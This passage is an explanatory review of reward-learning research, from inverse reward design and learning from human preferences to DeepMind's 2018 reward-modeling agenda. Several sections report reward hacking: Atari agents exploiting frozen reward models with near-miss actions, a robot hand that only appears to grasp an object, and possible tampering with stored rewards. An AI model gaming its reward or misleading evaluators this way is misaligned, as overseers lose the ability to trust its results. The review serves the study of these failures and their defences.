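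Inverse reward design avoided lava much better than the literal baseline in the two simple conditions, and the results with the fitted linear reward were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target, and the robot had to infer a linear reward from behavior it had planned on already-classified terrain.

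These results are encouraging but narrow. The measure considers only whether the robot avoids lava, so a robot that never moved would have got a perfect score. The designer was also simulated, with mistakes that followed a simple model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may make systematic errors and that planning inside the inference is too slow for complex environments. Their method also relies on linear rewards. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to what Alice wants, and the inference would be considering only wrong rewards.

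The robot's caution can lose it points. If the unknown square in the example holds gold worth 8 points, the straight route earns 16, but the robot still takes the detour and earns 6. More inference from the same proxy can't fix this because the proxy contains no information about the new square, so the natural remedy is to ask Alice.

### Choosing which question to ask

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single finished proxy with a series of questions. For each question, the designer picks the best of a small set of reward functions, and the robot updates its belief with the formula above.

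In one example, Alice designs a reward function for a program that buys plane tickets. She likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best one in the training set. Overnight flights never caused a problem in training, so she forgot to penalize them. Inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight is best. Asking Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that buys a $6 overnight flight and one that buys an $8 daytime flight, would reveal more. Neither is what she wants most, but her choice shows how she feels about overnight flights.

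A perfectly rational designer who picks her favorite of five reward functions can give only five different answers. If she compares them two at a time, the robot can learn which of the 120 possible rankings is hers. Small questions also make $\tilde Z$ easy to compute, since the sum covers only the options in the question.

The robot picks the question $Q$ with the highest expected information gain,

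$$H[\text{answer} \mid Q] - \mathbb{E}_{w^*}\, H[\text{answer} \mid Q, w^*],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favors questions whose answer the robot can't predict. The second penalizes questions that Alice would answer almost at random even if the robot knew exactly what she wanted. The researchers also tried "feature queries", in which Alice sets one or a few weights while the robot holds the rest fixed.

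They tested this on sets of 100 flights with 20 features each and on a 10×10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. The robot asked 20 questions in one training environment and was then tested in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, although large questions did better at the start. Actively chosen questions did better still. The robot could also learn a reward function with interactions between features by asking only about simple weighted sums. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident and performed badly.

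A program generated the answers using the same Boltzmann model the robot assumed, a weakness of most of these experiments. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that their method can't learn about a feature that is absent from training. So it solves the flight example but not the lava one, where changing the lava weight of any reward function on offer wouldn't change the behavior it produces.

### One reward function per environment

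Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same inference to make the designer's job easier. Designers normally look for one reward function that works in all their training environments, and fixing the behavior in one often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues had people write a separate reward function $\tilde w_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$ and then combined them:

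$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

A map with dirt and grass gives evidence about the trade-off between those two but not about gravel, though another map can provide that. The robot then plans with the average reward function under the resulting belief, so unlike the Lavaland robot, it ignores any remaining uncertainty.

Of the three papers, this one has the best evidence from human participants. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set rewards for five gridworlds. In another, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each participant tried both approaches. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it as easier.

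Part of the benefit could have come from treating the rewards as evidence rather than from writing them separately. Ratner and colleagues tested this by also applying inverse reward design to the single joint reward. This reduced the joint reward's regret in the gridworld study, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

In follow-up gridworld studies, the advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was about as hard as the whole problem. Separate rewards saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret stayed lower. The main limitation is that the experimenters showed participants the route the robot should take, so the studies tested whether people can turn a known behavior into numbers,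 but not whether they can do the harder job of deciding what the behavior should be.

### Later work on robots and conflicting rewards

Multiplying the evidence together works badly when the sources contradict each other. If Alice says she wants avocado toast but always eats cake, every candidate reward function looks very unlikely given one source or the other. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) instead proposed generating some trajectories from each of the two conflicting rewards, in random proportions, and running IRL on the mixture as if it came from one person. They proved that, measured by the true reward, following any reward function this method produces is at least as good as following the worse of the two original ones.

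That guarantee doesn't help if both sources are wrong. In the toy kitchen, one reward function strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both mildly favored pasta. The basic method made dough, which is useful for cake and toast but rules out pasta. That is sensible if one of the two reward functions is right. But if each has one wrong number, Alice might want pasta, and the robot should have saved the flour. A more cautious variant saved the flour but was less decisive when the sources agreed about what to do.

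*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) returns to the lava problem. Its system proposes new environments in which the current proxy may fail, and the designer revises the proxy after seeing them. In a simplified driving task, with both simulated designers and robotics experts, the system found harder test cases and improved the reward function faster. This addresses the gap in active inverse reward design, provided the simulator can generate the problem, which still requires someone to have thought of including lava.

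### Language and language models

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, 2022) treated sentences as proxy rewards. In its simulation, a guide tells a mushroom picker which mushroom to pick or describes a feature, such as "blue is bad". Guides concerned only with the current patch often give instructions and may exaggerate, while those concerned with future patches give accurate descriptions. A listener that reasons about why the guide chose those words usually learns more than one that takes them literally, but does worse if it wrongly assumes that the guide is thinking ahead. A follow-up, *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), tested this reasoning on 2,772 utterances from people and found that it helped substantially with instructions but hurt slightly with descriptions.

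Neither of these models was a large language model, and very little work applies inverse reward design to one. The closest-sounding papers solve different problems. *IR3* (2026) infers a reward function from a trained language model's responses, which is inverse reinforcement learning. *RDA* (2026) searches for a reward function that produces the behavior a designer has asked for, which is reward design rather than inverse reward design.

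A method closer to risk-averse planning comes from work on language models, which can exploit errors in a learned reward when trained on it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this by training five reward models and using the lowest of their scores. A larger reward model stood in for the human. When the system generated many answers and kept the one that scored best under this rule, the exploitation disappeared, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. With reinforcement learning, the rule reduced the exploitation, and a small penalty for drifting away from the original model eliminated what remained. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reported similar protection from a version that needs less computation than running several reward models.

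The rule for acting under uncertainty is much the same as in Lavaland, but here the uncertainty comes from disagreement among five models. They learned from identical data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples. If they all overrate the same bad answer, even the lowest score will be too high. Nothing in the ensemble accounts for what the training data left out, whereas the Lavaland robot was cautious about lava because it took into account that Alice's training maps contained none.

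## 2017–2018: Learning rewards from comparisons and demonstrations

Designers struggle to write a reward function, even for a robot that treats it only as evidence of what they want, and demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip or steer a one-legged robot through one, but almost anyone can pick the better of two attempts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, trained agents using only such comparisons.

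Other researchers had already tried learning from preferences. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, divides their work by whether the program learned a policy, a model that predicts preferences, or a reward function. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function, following the approach of Riad Akrour's team in 2012 and 2014. Akrour's team had asked people to compare whole runs of small tasks, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long, and represented the reward with neural networks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

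They also described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. The method leaves out the strategic teaching that the full game allows, because the algorithm takes every answer literally.

### How the algorithm works

The method uses two neural networks, a policy that plays and a reward model that scores what happens. Three processes run at the same time:

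1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The program trains the reward model to predict the person's answers.

To get a prediction out of the reward model, the program adds up the rewards $\hat r$ for all the steps in each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is then

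$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)},$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, and Elo ratings in chess follow the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

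If the predicted totals are 3 and 2, the first clip is preferred with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^2)$, or about 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same probability, so comparisons can't show whether the same amount should be added to every step's reward. The program therefore shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread.

The reward model's training minimizes the loss

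$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \big[\, \mu \log p + (1 - \mu) \log (1 - p) \,\big].$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and the label $\mu$ is 1 if she chose that clip, 0 if she chose the second and ½ for a tie. The program throws away pairs she couldn't compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second. Training raises the predicted rewards in the clip she chose and lowers them in the other, with larger changes when the predicted probability of her choice was lower. Researchers later used the same loss to train language models, with pieces of text in place of clips.

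The person never says which moment in a clip was good. Suppose she is judging Pong and prefers clips in which the ball gets past the opponent. A single comparison doesn't show that this was her reason, but over hundreds of comparisons the clips she prefers have this in common, so the network learns to assign reward to that moment.

Among several changes to this basic version, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which turns a prediction of $\hat P$ into $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. People hit the wrong key as often when the answer is obvious as when it isn't, and under the plain formula a slip on two clips whose totals differ by 10 would produce a loss of 10. With the correction, the loss can't exceed about 3.

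They also trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. For new questions, the program chose the pairs of clips on which the three predictions differed most. This is a rough version of how active inverse reward design chooses questions. On some tasks, random pairs worked better.

### Robots, backflips and Atari

The first tests used tasks with a known reward function that the agent couldn't see. Christiano and colleagues also had to remove less obvious hints about the reward. In the standard robot tasks, for example, a run ends when the robot falls over, so the agent could learn from the ending that falling matters. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also removed the penalty for large motor forces from the robots' true reward, because a person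 watching a clip can't see forces.

Most of the human feedback came from contractors, who took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. For comparison, a program gave "synthetic" feedback by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on the task with Ant, a four-legged robot. There, human feedback did much better because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

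Those instructions make the tests easier than real use. For a hopping robot, the contractors were told to judge first how far it moved to the right and then how high it was. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can communicate a goal that someone has already spelled out. The results from human feedback also came from single runs, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robots.

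The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 answers from people, agents usually did about as well as with synthetic feedback or slightly worse, often at a level that synthetic feedback reached with 40% fewer answers. The results varied a lot by game:

- In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic answers came close to or matched training on the true score.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, synthetic feedback eventually came close but took longer. With human feedback, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
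- In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents improved but never matched training on the true score.
- In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat the same learning algorithm trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns anything. The contractors rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking.

In their DeepMind post *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on games such as Q\*bert and Breakout.

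The most interesting results were for tasks that had no reward function. The hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye, so the results show what is possible but don't measure performance.

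Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run. People saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

Comparing clips worked better than comparing single frames, which would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than fitting the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip, even though the exact totals contain more information. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

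### Collecting all the labels at the start

In another variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the beginning of training, which worked badly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern forever.

The early answers were about an agent that had barely learned to play, so they covered only the situations a bad player gets into. As the agent improved, it reached situations nobody had judged, and the reward model had to extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that the model sometimes overestimates the reward in these situations, and the agent then learns to seek them out. The lava problem in inverse reward design has a similar cause, because the training data there also contains no evidence about the new situation. But an agent trained on a learned reward model is also pushed toward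 the model's errors, because overestimates increase its reward.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons have two weaknesses. The agent has to stumble on some good behavior before anyone can prefer it, and each comparison provides at most about one bit of information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix both by having an expert play the game first.

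Ibarz and colleagues started from a DeepMind method described in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). A network estimates the value of every action, and training on an expert's recorded games pushes the value of the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin. The agent then improves through its own play but keeps the expert's games in memory. The original method used the game's score as the reward, which they replaced with a reward model.

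Their agent first imitates the expert and then plays on its own, which provides the first 500 pairs of clips for an annotator to compare. The reward model learns from these comparisons, and the agent trains on the demonstrations again with the predicted rewards. Then, in each of 500 rounds, the agent plays 100,000 steps and the annotator makes new comparisons. The full schedule uses 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones use 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Whenever the agent reuses an old experience, the program scores it again with the latest reward model.

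The demonstrations can also train the reward model directly. In some runs, the program paired each clip from the agent's first games with a random clip from the expert's and recorded that the expert's was better. That added 1,000 answers to the first 500 without more human labeling. The method assumes that every expert clip is better than every clip from the agent's first games. This is often false for a particular pair, but the expert's clips are better on average if the expert is good.

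The table shows average scores in the nine games. The human scores are those of the professional game tester who provided the demonstrations. The learned-reward agent had the full schedule of synthetic answers plus the automatic ones. The imitation and true-reward scores come from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, which used the same demonstrations. They are slightly inflated because that paper reported each method's best stretch of play.

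| Game | Imitation only | Demonstrations + learned reward | Demonstrations + true reward | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | −20 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
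| Q\*bert | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 196 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The learned reward beat pure imitation in every game in this table. In Ibarz and colleagues' own comparison, about 1,000 answers were enough to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent much worse unless the program added the automatic comparisons. The agent also beat the human average in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, although Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only for Enduro and Pong. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent learned to tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

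Demonstrations helped more in games where points were harder to find by exploring. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 answers did better than one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. A single recorded game often made a clear difference. In Enduro, though, demonstrations made the agent worse because it could easily outplay the expert, and imitating her held it back.

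Ibarz and colleagues estimated that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 answers an hour, 6,800 answers take about nine hours, while the recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge took 20 minutes to play. But most of the data behind the estimate came from the program that always answers according to the true score, which was more reliable than the real annotators. The researchers converted its answers into the hours a person would have needed.

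### Where the learned reward went wrong

To check the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted reward against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The points lie on a straight line if the model matches the true reward up to a shift and a change of scale. With synthetic answers, the points for most games fell reasonably close to a line, especially over the longer stretches.

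The main difficulty was that a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. An annotator comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 gives the same answer as when the second is worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to see other pairs that connect the two amounts. This contributed to the low scores in Seaquest, where a submarine earns points for shooting enemies and for bringing divers to the surface. The reward model didn't capture how much more the divers were worth, and the agent never learned to surface. The penalty for running out of air was also too small to outweigh the extra time the agent got for shooting. In games with rare rewards, the problem was that most pairs of clips contained no points, so the answers were mostly ties.

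A reward model with a high loss could still be good enough to train an agent. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the theoretical minimum, the worst of the nine games. Cars in Enduro earn points continuously, so nearly identical clips often differ by a single point, and the synthetic annotator still prefers one of them. The reward model couldn't predict those preferences, but it learned that crashes are bad, which was enough for the agent to drive well.

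With human annotators, the reward models for Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong didn't match the score, and agents did clearly worse than with synthetic answers. Between 5% and 10% of the annotators' answers were wrong, which explains part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge but little of it in Breakout and Pong. The larger cause was that the annotators were trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying loses no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agents learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

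The same habit of rewarding progress had helped in Enduro and with the Ant robot in 2017. It works when the progress leads to the goal, but an annotator who sees less than two seconds at a time can't easily tell whether it will. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and that this trapped the agent in repetitive behavior instead of encouraging exploration.

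### Freezing the reward model

The Pong experiment left open whether the problem was just a poor set of answers. A reward model trained on 6,800 answers, collected throughout another agent's training, should be much harder to exploit. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the most successful run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. Unlike the original agent, the new one had the advantage of a finished reward model from its first move.

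An agent trained on a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one run from each of these three games, and in each the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual score collapsed. Anyone monitoring only the predicted reward would have thought training was going very well.

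*Specification Gaming Examples*, an online collection of reward hacking cases, describes what the agents did. In Hero, the agent fired shots that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved as if to grab a key but didn't, and in Private Eye it made moves that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect. In each case, the model gave the agent the reward for an event that seemed about to happen but never did.

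That fits Ibarz and colleagues' finding that the models were less accurate over short stretches than over long ones. If the original agent nearly always got the key after jumping at it, a model that rewarded the jump instead of the key would still have predicted the annotator's answers well. The error would have been harmless until an agent learned to jump and miss. Missing may even bring more reward than succeeding, because the agent can jump again at a key that is still there.

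Further answers from the annotator fix this. Suppose the model gives a total of 3 to a clip of the agent jumping for the key and missing, and 0 to a clip of it standing still. The preference formula then predicts with probability 95% that the annotator will prefer the jump. The agent scores no points in either clip, so she calls it a tie. The loss is 1.55, compared with 0.69 if the model had given both clips the same total, and training brings the two totals closer until the model no longer rewards the agent for missing the key. No one has to notice the exploit in advance, because the more often the agent uses it, the more often it appears in the clips and the sooner the annotator's answers correct the model.

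When the reward model is frozen, it gets no more feedback, so the agent can use the exploit indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only in this case. Agents trained with continuing feedback also went through periods when the predicted reward rose and the score fell, particularly when much of the feedback was wrong, but they recovered.

Their evidence for this is good for Atari, but the annotator in most of these runs was a program that read the true score and, unlike a person, could not be fooled. OpenAI reported that in its experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. More answers from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. DeepMind's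 2018 agenda, which built on both sets of experiments, therefore had to deal with tasks whose results people can't judge reliably by looking.

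## 2018: DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda and its first tests

In November 2018, Leike and colleagues set out how reward modeling might eventually work for tasks whose results people can't judge from a two-second clip, such as writing a novel or a research paper. They wanted to solve what they called the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that act in accordance with their user's intentions. They divided the problem in two. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

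### Separating what from how

In the backflip experiment, people judged only the result, and the robot learned which motor commands produced it. Reward modeling leaves the agent to work out which earlier actions led to a result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Two earlier families of methods, TAMER and COACH, leave much of this to the user, who rewards individual actions as they happen and so has to know whether an action that looks harmless now will cause trouble later. Imitation has a related limit, since an agent that copies an expert can rarely do much better than the expert.

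Keeping the two parts separate also lets developers switch to a better learning algorithm when one comes along. If an agent misbehaves, they can check whether the reward model is wrong or the agent is just bad at maximizing it.

In principle, a suitable reward function exists for any task that can be done acceptably. If $H$ is the set of all acceptable histories of behavior, one such function rewards the agent every few steps only if its history so far belongs to $H$. An optimal agent will then stay within $H$. Leike and colleagues call this example trivial, and it doesn't help a designer, who would already have to know $H$. They needed a reason to think that a neural network could learn a close enough approximation of such a reward function from a realistic amount of feedback.

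Their agenda therefore rests on two assumptions. One is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. In computer science, for example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because the user can't check a bare "yes" without working out the answer. Leike and colleagues argue that the user can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with.

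That reply seems too quick to me as a general defense.

Checking a proposed round trip always reveals a missed point, whereas a person can find a wrong explanation convincing. Judging whether OpenAI's robot hand had grasped an object was easy, but so was getting it wrong, because the hand only appeared to grasp it.

Leike and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working on agents more capable than people and be cheap enough that developers would have no incentive to train unaligned agents instead. They didn't insist on solving every theoretical problem, and pointed out that people reached the moon without unifying gravity with the other forces. They stressed that they could not guarantee success. They presented the agenda as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale, and warned against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried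 out.

They also limited the problem to one agent and one user, leaving aside whose preferences an agent should serve and how to trade off different people's preferences. In the comments on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the LessWrong post announcing the paper, Wei Dai objected that even this version assumes too much about the user. He argued that people judge well only in a limited range of situations, and that a capable agent might push a user outside that range by changing her surroundings. If the agent kept optimizing her unreliable judgments, a naive definition would still count it as aligned. Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it out of scope, because he thought aligning one agent with one user was the hardest technical part.

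### Five challenges and ten approaches

The agenda's first listed challenge is the amount of feedback. With unlimited feedback from the right situations, even a lookup table could store the correct reward function. Users can give only a limited amount, so the reward model has to generalize. Leike and colleagues thought this might become easier with agents that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, since the user would have less to teach.

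A related challenge is the feedback distribution. The reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, both to draw the agent towards good ones and to keep it away from bad ones. DeepMind's researchers considered inaccuracy on unvisited states more serious in a reward model than in a policy, because developers can sometimes retrain a broken policy if the reward model still works.

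Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into gaming and tampering. An agent games the reward when it exploits an error in the reward function, as the Atari agents did with frozen reward models. They called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". An agent tampers when it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the user's feedback or the reward value stored in memory. Players can run arbitrary code within Super Mario World, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model helps against gaming, but tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. The defenses also have to allow good solutions that people don't expect, such as the winning move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended.

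Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. A simulation can restart after a disaster, but the robot can't undo its mistake, so it has to learn about such outcomes without causing them.

The last challenge, the reward-result gap, is that an agent may behave badly even with a correct reward model. The agenda defines the gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the agent's behavior. The Enduro agent trained on the true score is an example, since it explored too poorly to earn much of the reward.

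The table lists the ten approaches and the challenges that each is meant to address.

| Approach | What it involves | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | Keep collecting feedback while the agent trains | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | Ask about behavior before it happens | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Existing data | Learn from films and text that people have already made | Amount of feedback |
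| Hierarchical feedback | Judge details and overall results separately | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | Use language for instructions, feedback and internal representations | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Predict outcomes and score them before acting | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Side-constraints | Block certain actions outright | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
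| Adversarial training | Search for failures and train on them | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |
| Uncertainty estimates | Ask the user or act cautiously when the reward model is unsure | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |
| Inductive bias | Design networks that generalize in the right way | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |

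Blocking an action can work better than penalizing it. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for breaking a door but can then exploit an error in the reward model that gives it 1 point per second. After 100 seconds, it has regained the points it lost. Blocking the action prevents the agent from breaking the door regardless of later rewards, but the user has to know which actions are dangerous.

Planning with a model of the environment offers a defense against tampering. If the agent considers a plan to overwrite its stored reward, it can score the predicted result with its current reward model. That model assigns no reward to a changed number in memory, so the agent gains nothing from the plan.

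The entry on inductive bias refers to how networks behave far from their training data. Many modern networks extrapolate linearly there, so the predicted reward can grow without limit as the input becomes more extreme. An agent that maximizes this prediction has an incentive to seek extreme inputs.

Leike and colleagues presented all ten as directions to explore. In 2018, online feedback had the most direct support, from the Atari runs, while some of the others had little more than estimates to support them. For instance, Leike and colleagues calculated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours in total, would cost around $50 million, but they didn't show how much a reward model would learn from the annotations.

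They also asked how anyone could tell that an agent was aligned. One proposal was a safety certificate, such as a score on a secret test held by a third party or a proof that a computer can check. Another was to split the agent into a planner that writes a readable plan and an executor that carries it out, so the user can approve the plan before the executor acts.

### Recursive reward modeling

An unaided person can't judge some outcomes at all. She may not understand machine code, and the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem may take too long to appear. For these tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling:

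1. The user trains an agent $A_1$ by ordinary reward modeling, on a task she can judge herself.
2. To train each later agent $A_k$, she uses the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ to help her judge its work. Her judgments train the reward model for $A_k$.

Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole novel to give one piece of feedback, which is far too slow. She first trains assistants to summarize the plot, describe how the characters develop, check spelling and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so she can judge the assistants' work and train them by reward modeling too. When the author agent finishes a draft, she uses the assistants' reports to judge how good it is.

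For this to work, each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. The assessment also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the ending makes sense, the author agent gets the same reward for a senseless ending as for a good one. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide the assessment and another point out what that division leaves out.

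They compared the method to formulas in logic. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for an outcome $x$ that the user approves, which corresponds to $\exists x\, \varphi(x)$, "there is an $x$ that passes". Leike gave an example with an assistant in the LessWrong discussion. One agent proposes a plan $x$, another names its largest weakness $y$, and the user decides whether the plan is still acceptable. The planning agent is now trying to satisfy

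$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y),$$

The statement "there is a plan that survives every criticism" combines "there is" with "for every". Each further level adds another alternation between the two, and formulas with finitely many alternations can express almost any formal statement that mathematicians care about. According to the paper, this suggests that the method could cover a very general range of tasks. In the same discussion, Christiano called the analogy loose because the agents don't find the best answer at each step.

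Recursive reward modeling is a form of iterated amplification, a more general framework that Christiano had developed. Iterated amplification repeats two steps. Amplification makes an existing agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and having the agent solve each one. Distillation then trains a new, efficient agent using that stronger system as the expert. In recursive reward modeling, the user and her assistant together form the stronger system, and reward modeling is the distillation step.

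Dai asked what was new about the proposal, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure, and Christiano said he understood that the DeepMind researchers had arrived at it mostly independently. The proposal does differ from another form of amplification, in which a model imitates an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, such a model would split the question into smaller ones about the population, the number of pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops store them. Recursive reward modeling splits up only the assessment of the answer, which the agent can reach by any method.

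An assistant's mistakes could mislead the user and end up in the next reward model. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors accumulate. They argued that if the errors stay within bounds, one could reason as in a proof by induction, where the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another. But if each generation preserved 98% of what the user cares about and nothing corrected the loss, only about 82% would remain after ten generations. Leike and colleagues hoped that groups of assistants, or agents trained to look for mistakes, would make small errors shrink.

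Groups help less when the assistants share a bias. If they all write flattering summaries, the user will overrate every draft. The paper includes no experiments on this. Researchers first tested assisted evaluation at scale years later, with language models.

### The role of language

The agenda treats language mainly as a channel between the user and the agent. A written instruction would specify which task the reward model should score, so one model could serve many tasks. Instructions would arrive separately from the agent's other observations, which should make them harder to fake. Users could also give feedback in ordinary sentences, if a program could translate these into the labels the reward model needs.

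The agents learned to act in an environment through reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues thought this framework could describe essentially all economically valuable work on a computer, for example as a series of mouse and keyboard actions. They suggested making language more central to the agent and training on existing text and video without labels. But they didn't single out text-predicting networks as the systems to align, and the novel-writing agent was only a thought experiment.

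### Learning rewards for instructions

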